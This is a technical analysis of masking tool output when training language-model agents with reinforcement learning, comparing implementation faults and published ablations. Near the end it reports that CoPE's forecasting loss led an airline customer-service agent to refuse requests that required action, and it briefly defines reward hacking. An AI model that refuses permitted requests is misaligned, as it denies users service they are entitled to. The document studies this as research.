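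Episodes that end inside tool output can lose their reward. Trainers often put the final reward on the last token of the trajectory, as verl does in one variant of GRPO. If a PPO trainer does the same and that token has a mask value of 0, verl's GAE code discards the reward. A failed episode that should score −1, as in ReTool's scheme of 1 for success and −1 for failure, would then count as 0. If failures already score 0, discarding the reward would change nothing. verl's GRPO code isn't affected because it sums rewards over all positions.

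Putting the reward on the last model-written token fixes this. The trainer can also remove any tool output at the end of the trajectory, since no later prediction depends on it. TRL has an option to mask truncated episodes entirely, which avoids the problem but discards their training signal.

### Storing each model call separately

A trainer can avoid the observation mask by storing each model call as its own training example, which needs only the usual split between prompt and response. The prompt is everything the model read before that call, including tool output, and the response is what the model sampled. The worked example becomes three training examples, with responses of 45, 50 and 55 tokens.

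This takes more computation because later prompts repeat earlier text. Excluding the original prompt, the three examples contain 45, 525 and 1,000 tokens, for a total of 1,570, compared with 1,000 for the single sequence. The gap grows with the number of calls, although a trainer that reuses computation for shared prefixes can avoid much of the extra computation.

The trainer must still treat the calls as parts of one episode. Suppose a successful attempt with reward 1 made three calls and a failed attempt with reward 0 made one. Averaging the rewards over calls gives a GRPO baseline of 0.75 instead of the correct 0.5 over attempts. Averaging the loss within each call would also give the first attempt three times the weight of the second. For PPO, the trainer has to carry advantages back from each stored call to the previous one.

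Separate storage is most useful when the harness rewrites the history. Long-running coding agents often replace dozens of old turns with a summary, so no single sequence contains both what the model wrote earlier and what it read later. *Agentic RL* argues that the objective is then undefined. Its workaround is to mask everything up to the last rewrite as prompt, which may leave a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands.

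That argument applies to a single joined sequence. The policy gradient only needs the probability of each sampled token given the context the model actually read, and separate storage preserves both. Fireworks AI, which hosts models and training, compromises by extending one sequence for as long as each new prompt continues the previous tokens exactly, and starting a new segment when a prompt diverges from them. The tokens on both sides of the rewrite remain trainable. If the policy wrote the summary, that call needs its own segment too.

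### Checks that catch these faults

The easiest check is to compare the lengths of the id, mask and log-probability lists, and the number of ones in the mask with the number of tokens the sampler generated. This catches the faulty verl sample and some re-encoding errors. PyTorch's TorchRL loss raises an error when the current and stored log-probabilities have different shapes, and the error message lists a mismatched masking strategy as a possible cause. These checks miss a mask that is shifted but still the right length. Decoding only the tokens whose mask value is one and reading a few episodes would reveal the shift, because fragments of tool output would appear in the text.

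Before the first update, a trainer can also recompute the log-probability of every model-written token and compare it with the value recorded during sampling. The weights haven't changed since then, so the ratio of the two probabilities should be close to 1. Hugging Face explains that it won't be exactly 1 because inference engines and training code round numbers differently. A token changed by re-encoding can have a ratio much further from 1. TRL clips such ratios by default when it samples with the vLLM inference engine, so a developer should inspect them before clipping.

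None of these checks would detect TorchRL's diluted KL term, because its mask lines up with its tokens. To test for that kind of fault, one can append 1,000 masked tokens to the end of a finished trajectory and recompute the loss. No model-written token comes after them, so the loss and its gradient should stay the same. In the worked example, TorchRL's KL term would fall by up to half.

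## What happens in experiments when the mask is removed?

Two teams found that search agents trained without the mask were less accurate, by 1.5 to 8.8 percentage points on average. Training collapsed for a third team, whose agent could also run code. Removing the mask has had mixed effects when the model writes its own search results. None of these teams reports a run that unmasks only the KL term.

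### Search agents become less accurate

Jin and colleagues used PPO to train 7- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models with and without the mask on retrieved passages. They trained the agents on questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, then tested them on those two benchmarks and five others.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, made the same comparison with the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and the same two sources of training questions. To avoid paying for search, they had a second language model write the documents during training. Its weights stayed fixed, so its documents count as environment output. They trained the agents with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method without a critic or clipping, and tested them with Google search.

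The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, first with the mask and then without it.

| Benchmark | Jin and colleagues, 7B | Jin and colleagues, 3B | Sun and colleagues, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 48.0 / 38.8 | 40.6 / 34.6 | 43.4 / 41.6 |
| TriviaQA | 63.8 / 56.7 | 58.7 / 48.4 | 63.8 / 61.0 |
| PopQA | 45.7 / 39.1 | 43.5 / 36.5 | 48.4 / 46.6 |
| HotpotQA | 43.3 / 32.5 | 28.4 / 24.1 | 32.2 / 29.8 |
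| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.2 / 32.1 | 27.3 / 24.4 | 35.6 / 33.6 |
| MuSiQue | 19.6 / 10.8 | 4.9 / 5.3 | 13.8 / 13.8 |
| Bamboogle | 43.2 / 30.4 | 8.8 / 10.4 | 15.3 / 15.3 |
| Average | 43.1 / 34.3 | 30.3 / 26.2 | 36.1 / 34.5 |

At 7 billion parameters, the mask improved Search-R1 on every benchmark, by 6 to 13 points. The average gain of 8.8 points is slightly larger than the gap between PPO and GRPO for the same model. At 3 billion parameters, the average gain was 4.1 points, and the unmasked agent was slightly ahead on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Jin and colleagues nevertheless write that the masked model "achieves consistently better performance". Both of the unmasked agent's leads are tiny, and on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, the lead is two answers.

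In these runs, the unmasked agents still learned to search, even though the extra terms from tool text interfered with the policy gradient. At 7 billion parameters, the unmasked agent scored 34.3%, compared with 30.4% for a standard pipeline that retrieves passages for the model without any training and 27.6% for a base model trained by reinforcement learning without search. At 3 billion, the unmasked agent scored 26.2%, just below the pipeline's 27.0% but above the 22.9% of the model trained without search.

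The Search-R1 gap may understate the harm of removing the mask. Jin and colleagues don't say whether any unmasked run diverged and had to resume from an earlier checkpoint. If one did, its score wouldn't reflect that failure. They also report one score per setting, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

In ZeroSearch the gap is only 1.5 points. Sun and colleagues call this a significant decline and also report a substantial drop in training reward without the mask. Except on Bamboogle, the test scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 questions per benchmark. The difference between the two agents' average scores would then have a standard error of about 1.3 points if their errors are independent. The standard error is probably lower because both agents answered the same questions, but the test scores alone are weak evidence of a decline. The exact ties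 on MuSiQue and Bamboogle could be a coincidence or a copying error.

Several differences between the two setups could explain why ZeroSearch lost less performance without the mask. Its simulated search engine returned five documents of about 30 words each, while Search-R1 allowed up to 500 tokens of retrieved text, so the unmasked loss probably covered less tool text per search. ZeroSearch also trained for 200 steps instead of 500, which left less time for damage to accumulate. Text from one language model may also be easier for another to predict than Wikipedia passages, which would make the gradients on it smaller. The two teams also used different models and algorithms, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

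### An agent with two tools collapses

Dong and colleagues removed the mask while training Tool-Star's 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. Without the mask, its average reward quickly fell to −1 and stayed there.

In their reward scheme, a correct answer in the right format earns at least 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0, and any response in the wrong format earns −1. An average of −1 therefore means nearly every response was in the wrong format. Dong and colleagues call this "strategy hacking", although this model earned the lowest possible reward and the term usually describes a model that earns a high reward without doing the task.

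GRPO cannot move the policy out of such a state, because when all eight attempts at a question score −1, their advantages are zero, and with a KL coefficient of zero no other term can change the policy.

Because the KL coefficient is zero, this ablation is also the most informative about which loss causes the collapse. There was no KL penalty to unmask, so the collapse must have come from the policy-gradient loss, provided no other setting changed. But the paper shows only a training curve, with no test scores for the unmasked model.

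The reason the format broke is less clear. An unmasked loss would also cover the tags that the harness puts around tool results. When a trajectory succeeds, the loss makes the model more likely to write those tags, and a model that writes its own result blocks may violate the format. When a trajectory fails, the loss keeps lowering the probability of the tool text, and the resulting changes to the shared weights could damage the model's own writing. Either process could produce the reported curve.

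Dong and colleagues suggest that feedback from several tools makes training less stable. They contrast their result with an earlier study that used a single tool and, by their account, saw no hacking. Their description of that study is ambiguous. Read literally, it means that masking did not lead to hacking, but the contrast makes sense only if removing the mask did not lead to hacking.

The results from Search-R1 and ZeroSearch fit this suggestion, since those agents had only a search engine and kept learning without the mask. But unlike Tool-Star, they also received no reward for format, so they couldn't have shown the same fall to −1. A better test would keep Tool-Star's algorithm and rewards, and unmask the search results and the interpreter output in separate runs.

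### Masking search results that the model wrote itself

The policy gradient has no terms for tool output because the policy didn't sample it, which justifies the mask. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested masking in a setting where this justification fails because the policy samples every token after the prompt. The model answers questions without a search engine. It writes a query, writes the "search results" from memory between information tags, and continues to reason from them.

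They still found that leaving the text between the information tags out of the loss improved accuracy. They used GRPO to train instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions from the same two sources as Search-R1. With the mask, the smaller model averaged 35.2% over six benchmarks and the larger one averaged 43.1%. Scores were lower without the mask, but the paper shows them only in a chart.

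In this setting the mask removes terms that belong in the gradient. The model's choice of passage affects the expected reward, just as its choice of query does when it uses a search engine. If the model recalls the right singer, it is more likely to answer correctly, but the masked loss has no term for this choice, so the model gets no direct credit for it.

The same reasoning applies to the KL term. The policy wrote the passage, so any divergence from the reference model there is part of the trajectory KL, and a mask would omit it. Fan and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, so the omitted penalty was probably small.

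The paper attributes the benefit to the mask keeping the model from simply copying retrieved information and making its reasoning more detailed. The second claim is based on the observation that masked training produced fuller reasoning. The first is doubtful, because the loss still rewards the model for copying retrieved text into a correct answer, even though that text is masked.

Another possible explanation is that masking reduces noise. In a long passage from memory, a few words may decide the answer, but GRPO gives every word the same advantage, so the rest receive credit or blame by chance. Masking the passage removes this noise, along with the useful signal from the few words that matter. If the loss is an average over unmasked tokens, masking also gives more weight to the queries, reasoning and answer.

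The advantage of masking did not carry over to a second training method. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the trainer has no reference answers and rewards agreement with the most common answer among the model's own attempts. Fan and colleagues report these average scores:

| Model | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.7 | 44.8 |
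| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 40.5 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.3 | 48.4 |

Three of the four models did better without the mask. The larger Qwen model gained 9.1 points, more than the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent gained from having the mask, though Fan and colleagues describe the unmasked results as "slightly better". The fourth model did better with the mask, and more than half of its total difference came from MuSiQue.

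TTRL trained these models on questions from their test benchmarks, without the answers. That may favour the unmasked loss, which can directly reinforce whatever recalled information leads to the majority answer. The scores therefore don't show whether the unmasked models would do better on new questions.

These results make it harder to say why masking helped Search-R1. Some of the 8.8-point gain may have come from lower noise or from the greater weight on the model's own tokens, which can help whether the model or a tool wrote the masked text. The results don't undermine the case for masking real tool output, because the terms it omits don't belong in the gradient.

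### The KL term was never tested alone

Removing the mask adds tool text to the policy-gradient loss and may also add it to the KL term. At the same time, it can change the denominator of the loss and, with PPO, the training of the critic. None of the four papers reports a run that isolates the KL term by including tool output only in the KL penalty.

Tool-Star rules out the KL term as the cause of its collapse but doesn't show what an active KL term would do. Search-R1 used a positive KL coefficient but doesn't say whether its unmasked runs also removed the mask from the KL penalty. ZeroSearch includes a KL term in its training objective but describes the ablation only as removing the loss mask on document tokens. SSRL's comparison involves text that the policy wrote, so an unmasked KL term would be correct there.

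The relative size of the gradients suggests that the KL term contributed little to Search-R1's drop in accuracy, at least if the term was in the loss. On an observation token, the gradient of the policy-gradient loss is proportional to the advantage, while the gradient of the $k_3$ estimate is proportional to $\beta(1-r)$, where $r$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. With an advantage of 0.3 and $\beta = 0.001$, the two gradients are equal in size only if $r$ is about 300, and for most tokens $r$ would be far closer to 1.

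A penalty in the reward could do more harm, as in the earlier example of a 0.042 bonus for retrieving badly predicted text. That bonus could change which query the model chooses when two have similar success rates, but not when one usually leads to the right answer and the other usually doesn't.

The denominator is a more likely confounder. Without the mask, the denominator in Search-R1's formula also counts tool output, which reduces the weight of each model-written token. The agent could then learn less from its own choices even if training on the tool text did no harm. To measure this effect, a trainer could keep the mask but divide by the full trajectory length.

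Errors in the advantages are a less likely cause. Jin and colleagues set both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 1, so including the tool output in the advantage calculation would change nothing unless KL penalties were applied to its tokens.

The ablations also provide little evidence on whether a model should learn to predict tool output in some other way, because they put tool text into a loss weighted by advantages, which can be negative. The supervised experiments in *FireAct* trained on successful trajectories with a constant positive weight, and the mask had no consistent effect. ECHO's separate loss for terminal output, covered in a later section, also has no advantage weights.

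### Training can still become unstable with the mask on

A correct mask removes one source of instability, but Fan and colleagues found another when they changed which model wrote the search results. In their usual method, the policy writes the results, so the results can improve during training. In a second set of runs, a frozen copy of the starting model wrote them instead. The results were then environment output, and they kept them masked, as the theory requires.

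Without the mask, training collapsed after about 100 steps, and rewards either stopped rising or fell sharply. The average score dropped from 35.2% to 21.9% for the smaller Llama model and from 43.1% to 22.4% for the larger one, close to the 20.7% and 25.0% that the untrained models reached when simply prompted to reason step by step. The smaller Qwen model fell from 26.0% to 10.2%, and the larger one from 30.2% to 18.9%. The 18.9% is the average of the larger model's six separate scores, but the paper gives that average as 22.6%.

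Freezing the model that writes the documents does not always cause a collapse. Sun and colleagues also used a frozen language model as the search engine, and their agents kept improving. They had fine-tuned the model to imitate real search results, and its prompt included the correct answer. Even with a 3-billion-parameter simulator that was not fine-tuned, a Qwen agent of the same size reached 29.4%, compared with 34.5% with the best simulator. So the usefulness of the documents may matter more than whether the model that writes them is frozen.

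With the mask on, Jin and colleagues also trained agents that received one, three or five passages per search. The five-passage agent had the highest reward during the first 200 steps, but its reward then declined and became less stable. Its final average score was 40.0%, compared with 43.1% for three passages and 37.5% for one. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra passages were often irrelevant and may have taught the agent to rely less on its search results.

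Sun and colleagues tried to limit such problems by starting with mostly useful documents and making noisy ones more common as training went on. Compared with a constant 50% chance of noisy documents, this raised average accuracy from 32.6% to 34.5% for a Qwen agent and from 34.8% to 36.1% for a Llama agent. But the chance of noise for the Qwen agent rose only from 0 to 25%, so it saw fewer noisy documents at every stage. For the Llama agent, the chance rose from 25% to 50%. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gradual increase and how much from cleaner documents.

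Tool output can also destabilise training through the tokens the model writes after it. Suppose an unfamiliar error log leaves the model with 20 equally likely ways to continue. Whichever token it samples is unlikely and therefore produces a large gradient, as unlikely tool text does in an unmasked loss. The average gradient over many samples is still correct, but each batch is noisier. The mask doesn't prevent this, because the model wrote these tokens and they belong in the loss.

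The importance ratio is also less stable for unlikely tokens. If an update raises a token's logit by 0.2 and leaves the others alone, a token with a probability of 0.95 becomes about 0.9% more likely. A token with a probability of 0.001 becomes 22% more likely, which is outside a clip range of 0.2. Small numerical differences between the program that samples text and the one that trains the model also change the ratio more for unlikely tokens.

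Clipping gives only partial protection. If a token has a negative advantage and its probability has risen since sampling, PPO and GRPO don't clip the ratio, so that the loss can push the probability back down. When such a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.005, its ratio is 5 and its loss is five times as large as at the first update. A few tokens like this after a strange tool result could dominate a batch's loss.

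The reward curves in these papers don't show whether this mechanism caused any of the collapses. A trainer could check by recording the probabilities and gradient sizes of the first few model-written tokens after each tool result. If the gradient spikes where these tokens are unlikely, the mask is not the problem, and the fix has to target the tool output itself or the updates on the tokens that follow it.

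## Should the model be trained to predict tool output after all?

Training an agent to predict tool output can make it more successful, provided the trainer uses a separate prediction loss that isn't multiplied by the advantage. The best published results double a terminal agent's success rate, but other teams' results range from clear gains to declines. The weight given to the prediction loss appears to explain part of the difference.

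### How a prediction loss differs from an unmasked policy gradient

Unmasking tool output in the policy-gradient loss multiplies each tool token's gradient by the advantage, and search agents trained that way were less accurate. An observation-prediction loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the same tokens, with a fixed positive weight. In ECHO, Shrivastava and colleagues add one to GRPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Env}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Env}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}'}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

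The GRPO loss still covers only model-written tokens. $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observation tokens in the trajectory, $\mathcal{O}'$ is the part that the terminal produced, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new loss (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GAE). The harness's warnings are in $\mathcal{O}$ but not in $\mathcal{O}'$. Shrivastava and colleagues left them out because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps and had little more to learn from them. Both losses use the same forward pass, so the trainer only has to read log-probabilities at more positions.

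In the earlier example of a live search engine that returns "Britney" or "Perfume" equally often, an unmasked policy gradient raises the probability of "Britney" even when the model's forecast is already right. The prediction loss has an expected gradient of zero there. In general, if $P$ is the tool's output distribution at history $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim P}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(o \mid h)\big] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

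where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the tool's output, which no amount of training can reduce. Minimising this loss pulls the model's predictions towards the real environment, whatever the reference model would predict. GRPO's KL term would pull them towards the reference model's predictions if it were unmasked, so a trainer who adds a prediction loss should keep it masked.

The prediction loss also provides a training signal when every attempt at a task fails and GRPO provides none, because the terminal has returned directory listings, error messages and test results that depend on the agent's commands. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that a model has to keep track of the machine's state to predict this text well, and that the same knowledge helps it choose commands.

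### ECHO's weight and its results

Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.2, and those from 0.01 to 0.05 helped. With smaller values, the prediction loss fluctuated or rose. At 0.1 the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 training could collapse into episodes whose terminal output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

The useful weights on the observation loss are small. The worked example in the first section has 150 model-written tokens and 850 observation tokens. If each loss is averaged over its own tokens, a loss weight of 0.05 gives each observation token a weight of 0.05/850. A model-written token with an advantage of 1 gets 1/150, which is 113 times as much. In an unmasked policy-gradient loss with the same advantage, each observation token would get 1/1,000, which is 17 times its weight in ECHO.

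The collapse at 0.2 looks as if the agent had learned to choose dull commands to keep its prediction loss low. But ECHO gives it no direct incentive to do so. The full gradient of the expected prediction loss has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Env}}] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Env}}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Env}}\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

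The second part of the gradient would make commands with unpredictable output less likely. ECHO omits this part because it differentiates only the log-probabilities of the output and treats the commands as fixed. The collapse therefore probably came from interference in the shared weights. Subtracting the prediction loss from the reward would restore the second part and reward the agent for running commands whose output it can already predict.

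Shrivastava and colleagues measured pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. With GRPO alone, Qwen3-8B scored 2.70% and Qwen3-14B scored 5.17%. Adding the prediction loss roughly doubled both rates, to 5.17% for the smaller model and 10.79% for the larger one. When they started from a version of the 8B model that its developers had fine-tuned on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, adding the loss raised the rate only from 7.64% to 7.87%.

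With five attempts per task, these percentages correspond to 12 and 23 successes out of 445 for the 8B model, 48 for the 14B model with ECHO, and 34 and 35 for the expert-tuned model. Shrivastava and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.5 points for each rate. If the errors are independent, the 8B gain is a little over one standard error of the difference, and the 14B gain is more than two and a half standard errors.

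The evidence is stronger on 100 held-out tasks of the kind used in training, where all three models improved. Two rose from 54.9% to 63.7% and from 60.3% to 65.0%, and the expert-tuned model rose from 63.5% to 73.1%. On these tasks, the 8B model with ECHO and no demonstrations matched the expert-tuned model with plain GRPO. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it closed half the gap. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that predicting output teaches an agent how terminals respond, while demonstrations also teach it strategy, such as which command to try first and when to stop.

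### Predicting tool output before reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues apply the prediction loss only before reinforcement learning. Their method, ActObs, fine-tunes a model on another model's terminal trajectories, weighting all action and observation tokens equally. They then train it with GRPO, masking tool output as usual. They fine-tune the comparison model on the same trajectories but compute the loss only on action tokens.

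After fine-tuning alone, the two versions scored about the same, which fits FireAct's finding that masking had no consistent effect in supervised training. After GRPO, their scores differed. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

| Model and fine-tuning | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, actions only | 5.6 | 11.1 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
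| Qwen3-4B, ActObs | 7.2 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, actions only | 12.3 | 18.7 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, ActObs | 11.0 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

The smaller model improved at every number of attempts. The larger 8B model became less reliable on a single attempt but solved 24 of the 89 tasks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 21. Both differences for the 8B model are a little under two standard errors, and those errors account only for random variation between attempts, not variation between training runs.

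Results at intermediate weights support the trade-off between pass@8 and pass@1 at 8B. As Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on observations from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.4%, 11.0% and 11.0%. They attribute the pass@8 gain to exploration, because the ActObs model stays less certain about arguments, flags and file paths, so its repeated attempts differ more. Extra randomness alone didn't reproduce the gain, since the action-only model solved no additional tasks when they raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the ActObs model's.

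The timing of the observation training also mattered. A model trained for one epoch on observations and then one on actions ended with the same 23.6% at pass@16 as the action-only model. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far GRPO had moved each 8B model from its starting checkpoint, using a KL divergence over action tokens on a fixed set of trajectories. The ActObs model had moved the least. Predicting tool output during fine-tuning thus reduced later drift in the agent's actions, although the loss didn't use a reference model.

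### Other teams' runs with a prediction loss

Zhang and colleagues also ran ECHO themselves, from both kinds of starting model. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both tested cross-entropy on tool output as a baseline for their own methods. Besides terminal tasks, the experiments used ALFWorld's household tasks, a simulated shop called WebShop, and ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science experiments. The table gives success rates on a single attempt.

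| Team | Starting model | Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with cross-entropy on tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 4B, tuned on actions | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8B, tuned on actions | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4B, ActObs | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8B, ActObs | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 11.0 | 11.4 |
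| Yu and colleagues | 7B | ALFWorld | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | 7B | WebShop | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | 7B | ScienceWorld | 64.5 | 67.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.5B | ALFWorld | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.5B | WebShop | 60.6 | 57.2 |

Five of the nine comparisons favour the prediction loss and four go against it. Even within a single row, the result can depend on the metric. In the second row, pass@1 fell by 2.7 points but pass@16 rose from 23.6% to 25.8%. On ScienceWorld, the success rate rose while the average score, which gives partial credit, fell from 52.8 to 44.8.

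The starting model may account for some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' models had all had supervised tuning on terminal trajectories, and Shrivastava and colleagues found almost no gain on this benchmark when they started from their expert-tuned model. The loss weight of 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues used may also have been too high. Shrivastava and colleagues give the same weight for all their runs in the main text, but their appendix lists 0.02 for the expert-tuned start. Zhang and colleagues also trained for 135 steps instead of 500, so the loss had less time to help.

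### A clipped loss for noisy output

Much tool output is unpredictable in ways that don't matter to the task. A WebShop results page contains product codes such as "B07DKGJR74", and Lu and colleagues found that the model gave one fragment of that code a probability of about one in a trillion. They examined 1,000 of the lowest-probability tokens and judged that 81% were surface details, mainly product codes, while 0.2% carried information critical to the task.

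Cross-entropy pushes hardest on exactly these tokens, since its gradient on the logit of a token with probability $p$ has size $1-p$. Lu and colleagues replace $-\log p$ with $1-p$, whose gradient has size $p(1-p)$. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the push shrinks from 0.999 to 0.001. They also drop any token whose probability already exceeds 0.2, to avoid memorising one particular response. With $n$ tokens in the observation, the loss is

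$$\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,p_i \le 0.2}(1-p_i).$$

Unlike cross-entropy, this loss doesn't pull predictions towards the tool's true distribution, because the expected value of $1-p$ is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the single most likely token. If a search returns one page 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the unclipped loss is lowest when the model gives the first page a probability of 100%. With the cut-off at 0.2, training stops pushing the probability up long before it reaches that level.

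The loss covers only the 75% of transitions in which the model was least certain of its action. For each group of attempts at one task, the loss's weight is 1 minus the ratio of the group's average return to the maximum return, so the weight falls as the agent improves.

For the 1.5B model, this method raised success on ALFWorld from 70.0% to 77.9% and on WebShop from 60.6% to 68.6%, averaged over three training runs. When Lu and colleagues paired actions with the wrong observations, the scores were 72.2% and 61.2%, so most of the gain depended on learning what each action does. The largest gain was for a 3B Llama model, which scored 4.0% on WebShop with plain GRPO and 62.2% with the added loss. Search agents gained less. With GRPO, their average over seven question-answering benchmarks rose by only 0.9 points at both 3B and 7B, perhaps because predicting an encyclopedia passage teaches little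 about how to search.

The comparison with cross-entropy is less decisive than it looks from the scores. Lu and colleagues swapped in cross-entropy without describing any change to the weight, which is 0.4 for a group with 60% success. That is eight times ECHO's usual weight, and Shrivastava and colleagues saw training collapse at 0.2. The clipped loss can tolerate a large weight because its push on a token never exceeds $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. With a weight of 0.4, the most it can push is 0.064, close to ECHO's maximum of 0.05. Some of the clipped loss's advantage may therefore come from its smaller weighted push. A run with cross-entropy at a weight of 0.05 would test this.

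### Forecasting actions instead

Yu and colleagues object that observations are poor targets even with such corrections. Web pages and logs consist mostly of text irrelevant to the next decision, and each observation reveals only the immediate effect of one action. They train the model to forecast its own next few actions. At each history $h_t$ in a successful trajectory, the trainer appends an instruction to forecast, followed by the actions that the agent went on to take, and adds

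$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AF}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{S}}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t, \ldots, a_{t+K} \mid h_t, \text{forecast instruction})$$

to the GRPO loss with a weight of 0.01. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of successful attempts at the task, and $K = 2$ worked best. The targets skip the tool output between the actions. In the worked example, the model would have to forecast the first query, the query about Britney Spears and the answer "McComb", all before seeing any passages. Such targets teach planning where later steps follow from the task, but here they amount to guessing what the search will find. Yu and colleagues saw some of this cost when a longer horizon of $K = 4$ did slightly worse.

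The CoPE method scored higher than ECHO on all three simulated benchmarks: 95.5% against 94.5% on ALFWorld, 77.0% against 71.5% on WebShop, and 72.5% against 67.5% on ScienceWorld. The rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 episodes per benchmark. If so, the largest lead is only a little more than one standard error.

Success filtering is essential to the method. When Yu and colleagues included failed trajectories, reward fell to zero within a few steps. But the filter also removes any forecasting signal from tasks the agent never solves, whereas ECHO can learn from every failure.

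The filter can also skew behaviour. On customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, CoPE raised the success rate from 17.5% to 29.4% for retail but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.2% for airlines. In 38% of the airline tasks, the right outcome is to leave the database unchanged, so an agent can succeed by refusing the request. Refusals were therefore common among the early successes, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the forecasting loss led the agent to refuse on tasks that required action too.

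### What happens to predictions that nothing trains

If tool output is masked from the loss, the model's predictions of it can drift as training changes the shared weights. The measured drift depends on the kind of training.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is split. In Shrivastava and colleagues' tests, GRPO alone barely changed cross-entropy on terminal output, while ECHO lowered it sharply on the same text. With ECHO, the 8B model's cross-entropy fell from 0.29 to 0.07 nats per token on tasks like those in training, and from 0.46 to 0.32 and 0.35 to 0.25 on two less familiar sets.

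Lu and colleagues found that GRPO made the model worse at predicting observations. On 256 unseen ALFWorld cases, the 1.5B model's perplexity on the next observation rose from 1.81 to 1.98 (cross-entropy from 0.59 to 0.68 nats per token), and its accuracy at picking the real outcome from eight options fell from 28% to 22%. With their clipped loss, perplexity fell to 1.38 and accuracy rose to 42%. Their training pipeline included a KL term against a reference model, but at the strength they used, it didn't prevent the decline under GRPO.

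Supervised tuning on actions alone harmed the prediction of terminal output more clearly than GRPO did. On 300 held-out trajectories, Zhang and colleagues' action-only model predicted terminal output worse than the untuned base model across most of each observation. Their ActObs model predicted it better than the base model, including error lines and shell prompts. Update size may explain part of the difference between supervised tuning and GRPO, since the peak learning rate in the supervised stage was ten times that in the GRPO stage.

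They trace the damage to gradients. At the start of tuning, the action and observation gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.83, but within 20 steps it had fallen to about zero. By the end of action-only tuning, the observation gradient was about 41 times as large as the action gradient, whereas under ActObs it was half as large. The near-zero similarity explains why learning actions stopped improving the predictions, but not why the predictions got worse, because a small step at right angles to a gradient leaves its loss unchanged. The similarity could have been slightly negative, within the measurement noise, and the effect could have added up over hundreds of steps.

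The result affects the choice of reference model. Recipes often fine-tune on actions first and use that checkpoint as the reference for reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning has damaged the checkpoint's predictions of tool output, even a well-designed penalty for moving away from those predictions would preserve the damage. A loss on predicting tool output could repair it, because it trains the model on the tool's actual output.

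### Memorised content, lost capacity and invented results

Masking removes the direct incentive to memorise tool output, and a prediction loss restores it. This matters when a tool returns private records, or database rows that also appear in the test. Clipping reduces the pressure on the least predictable tokens but doesn't guarantee that the model forgets them. As the model's probability for a product code rises over repeated visits to the same page, the push from the clipped loss grows until the cut-off. ECHO's larger improvement on tasks like those in training could partly come from learning recurring file names and formats, but its improvement on the other two sets shows that the model also learned something more general.

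Model size alone doesn't explain which models benefit from predicting tool output. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that acting and predicting compete more in a small model, which would explain why ECHO helped the 14B model more on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But on their own held-out tasks the 8B model gained more, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments pass@1 rose for the 4B model and fell for the 8B model.

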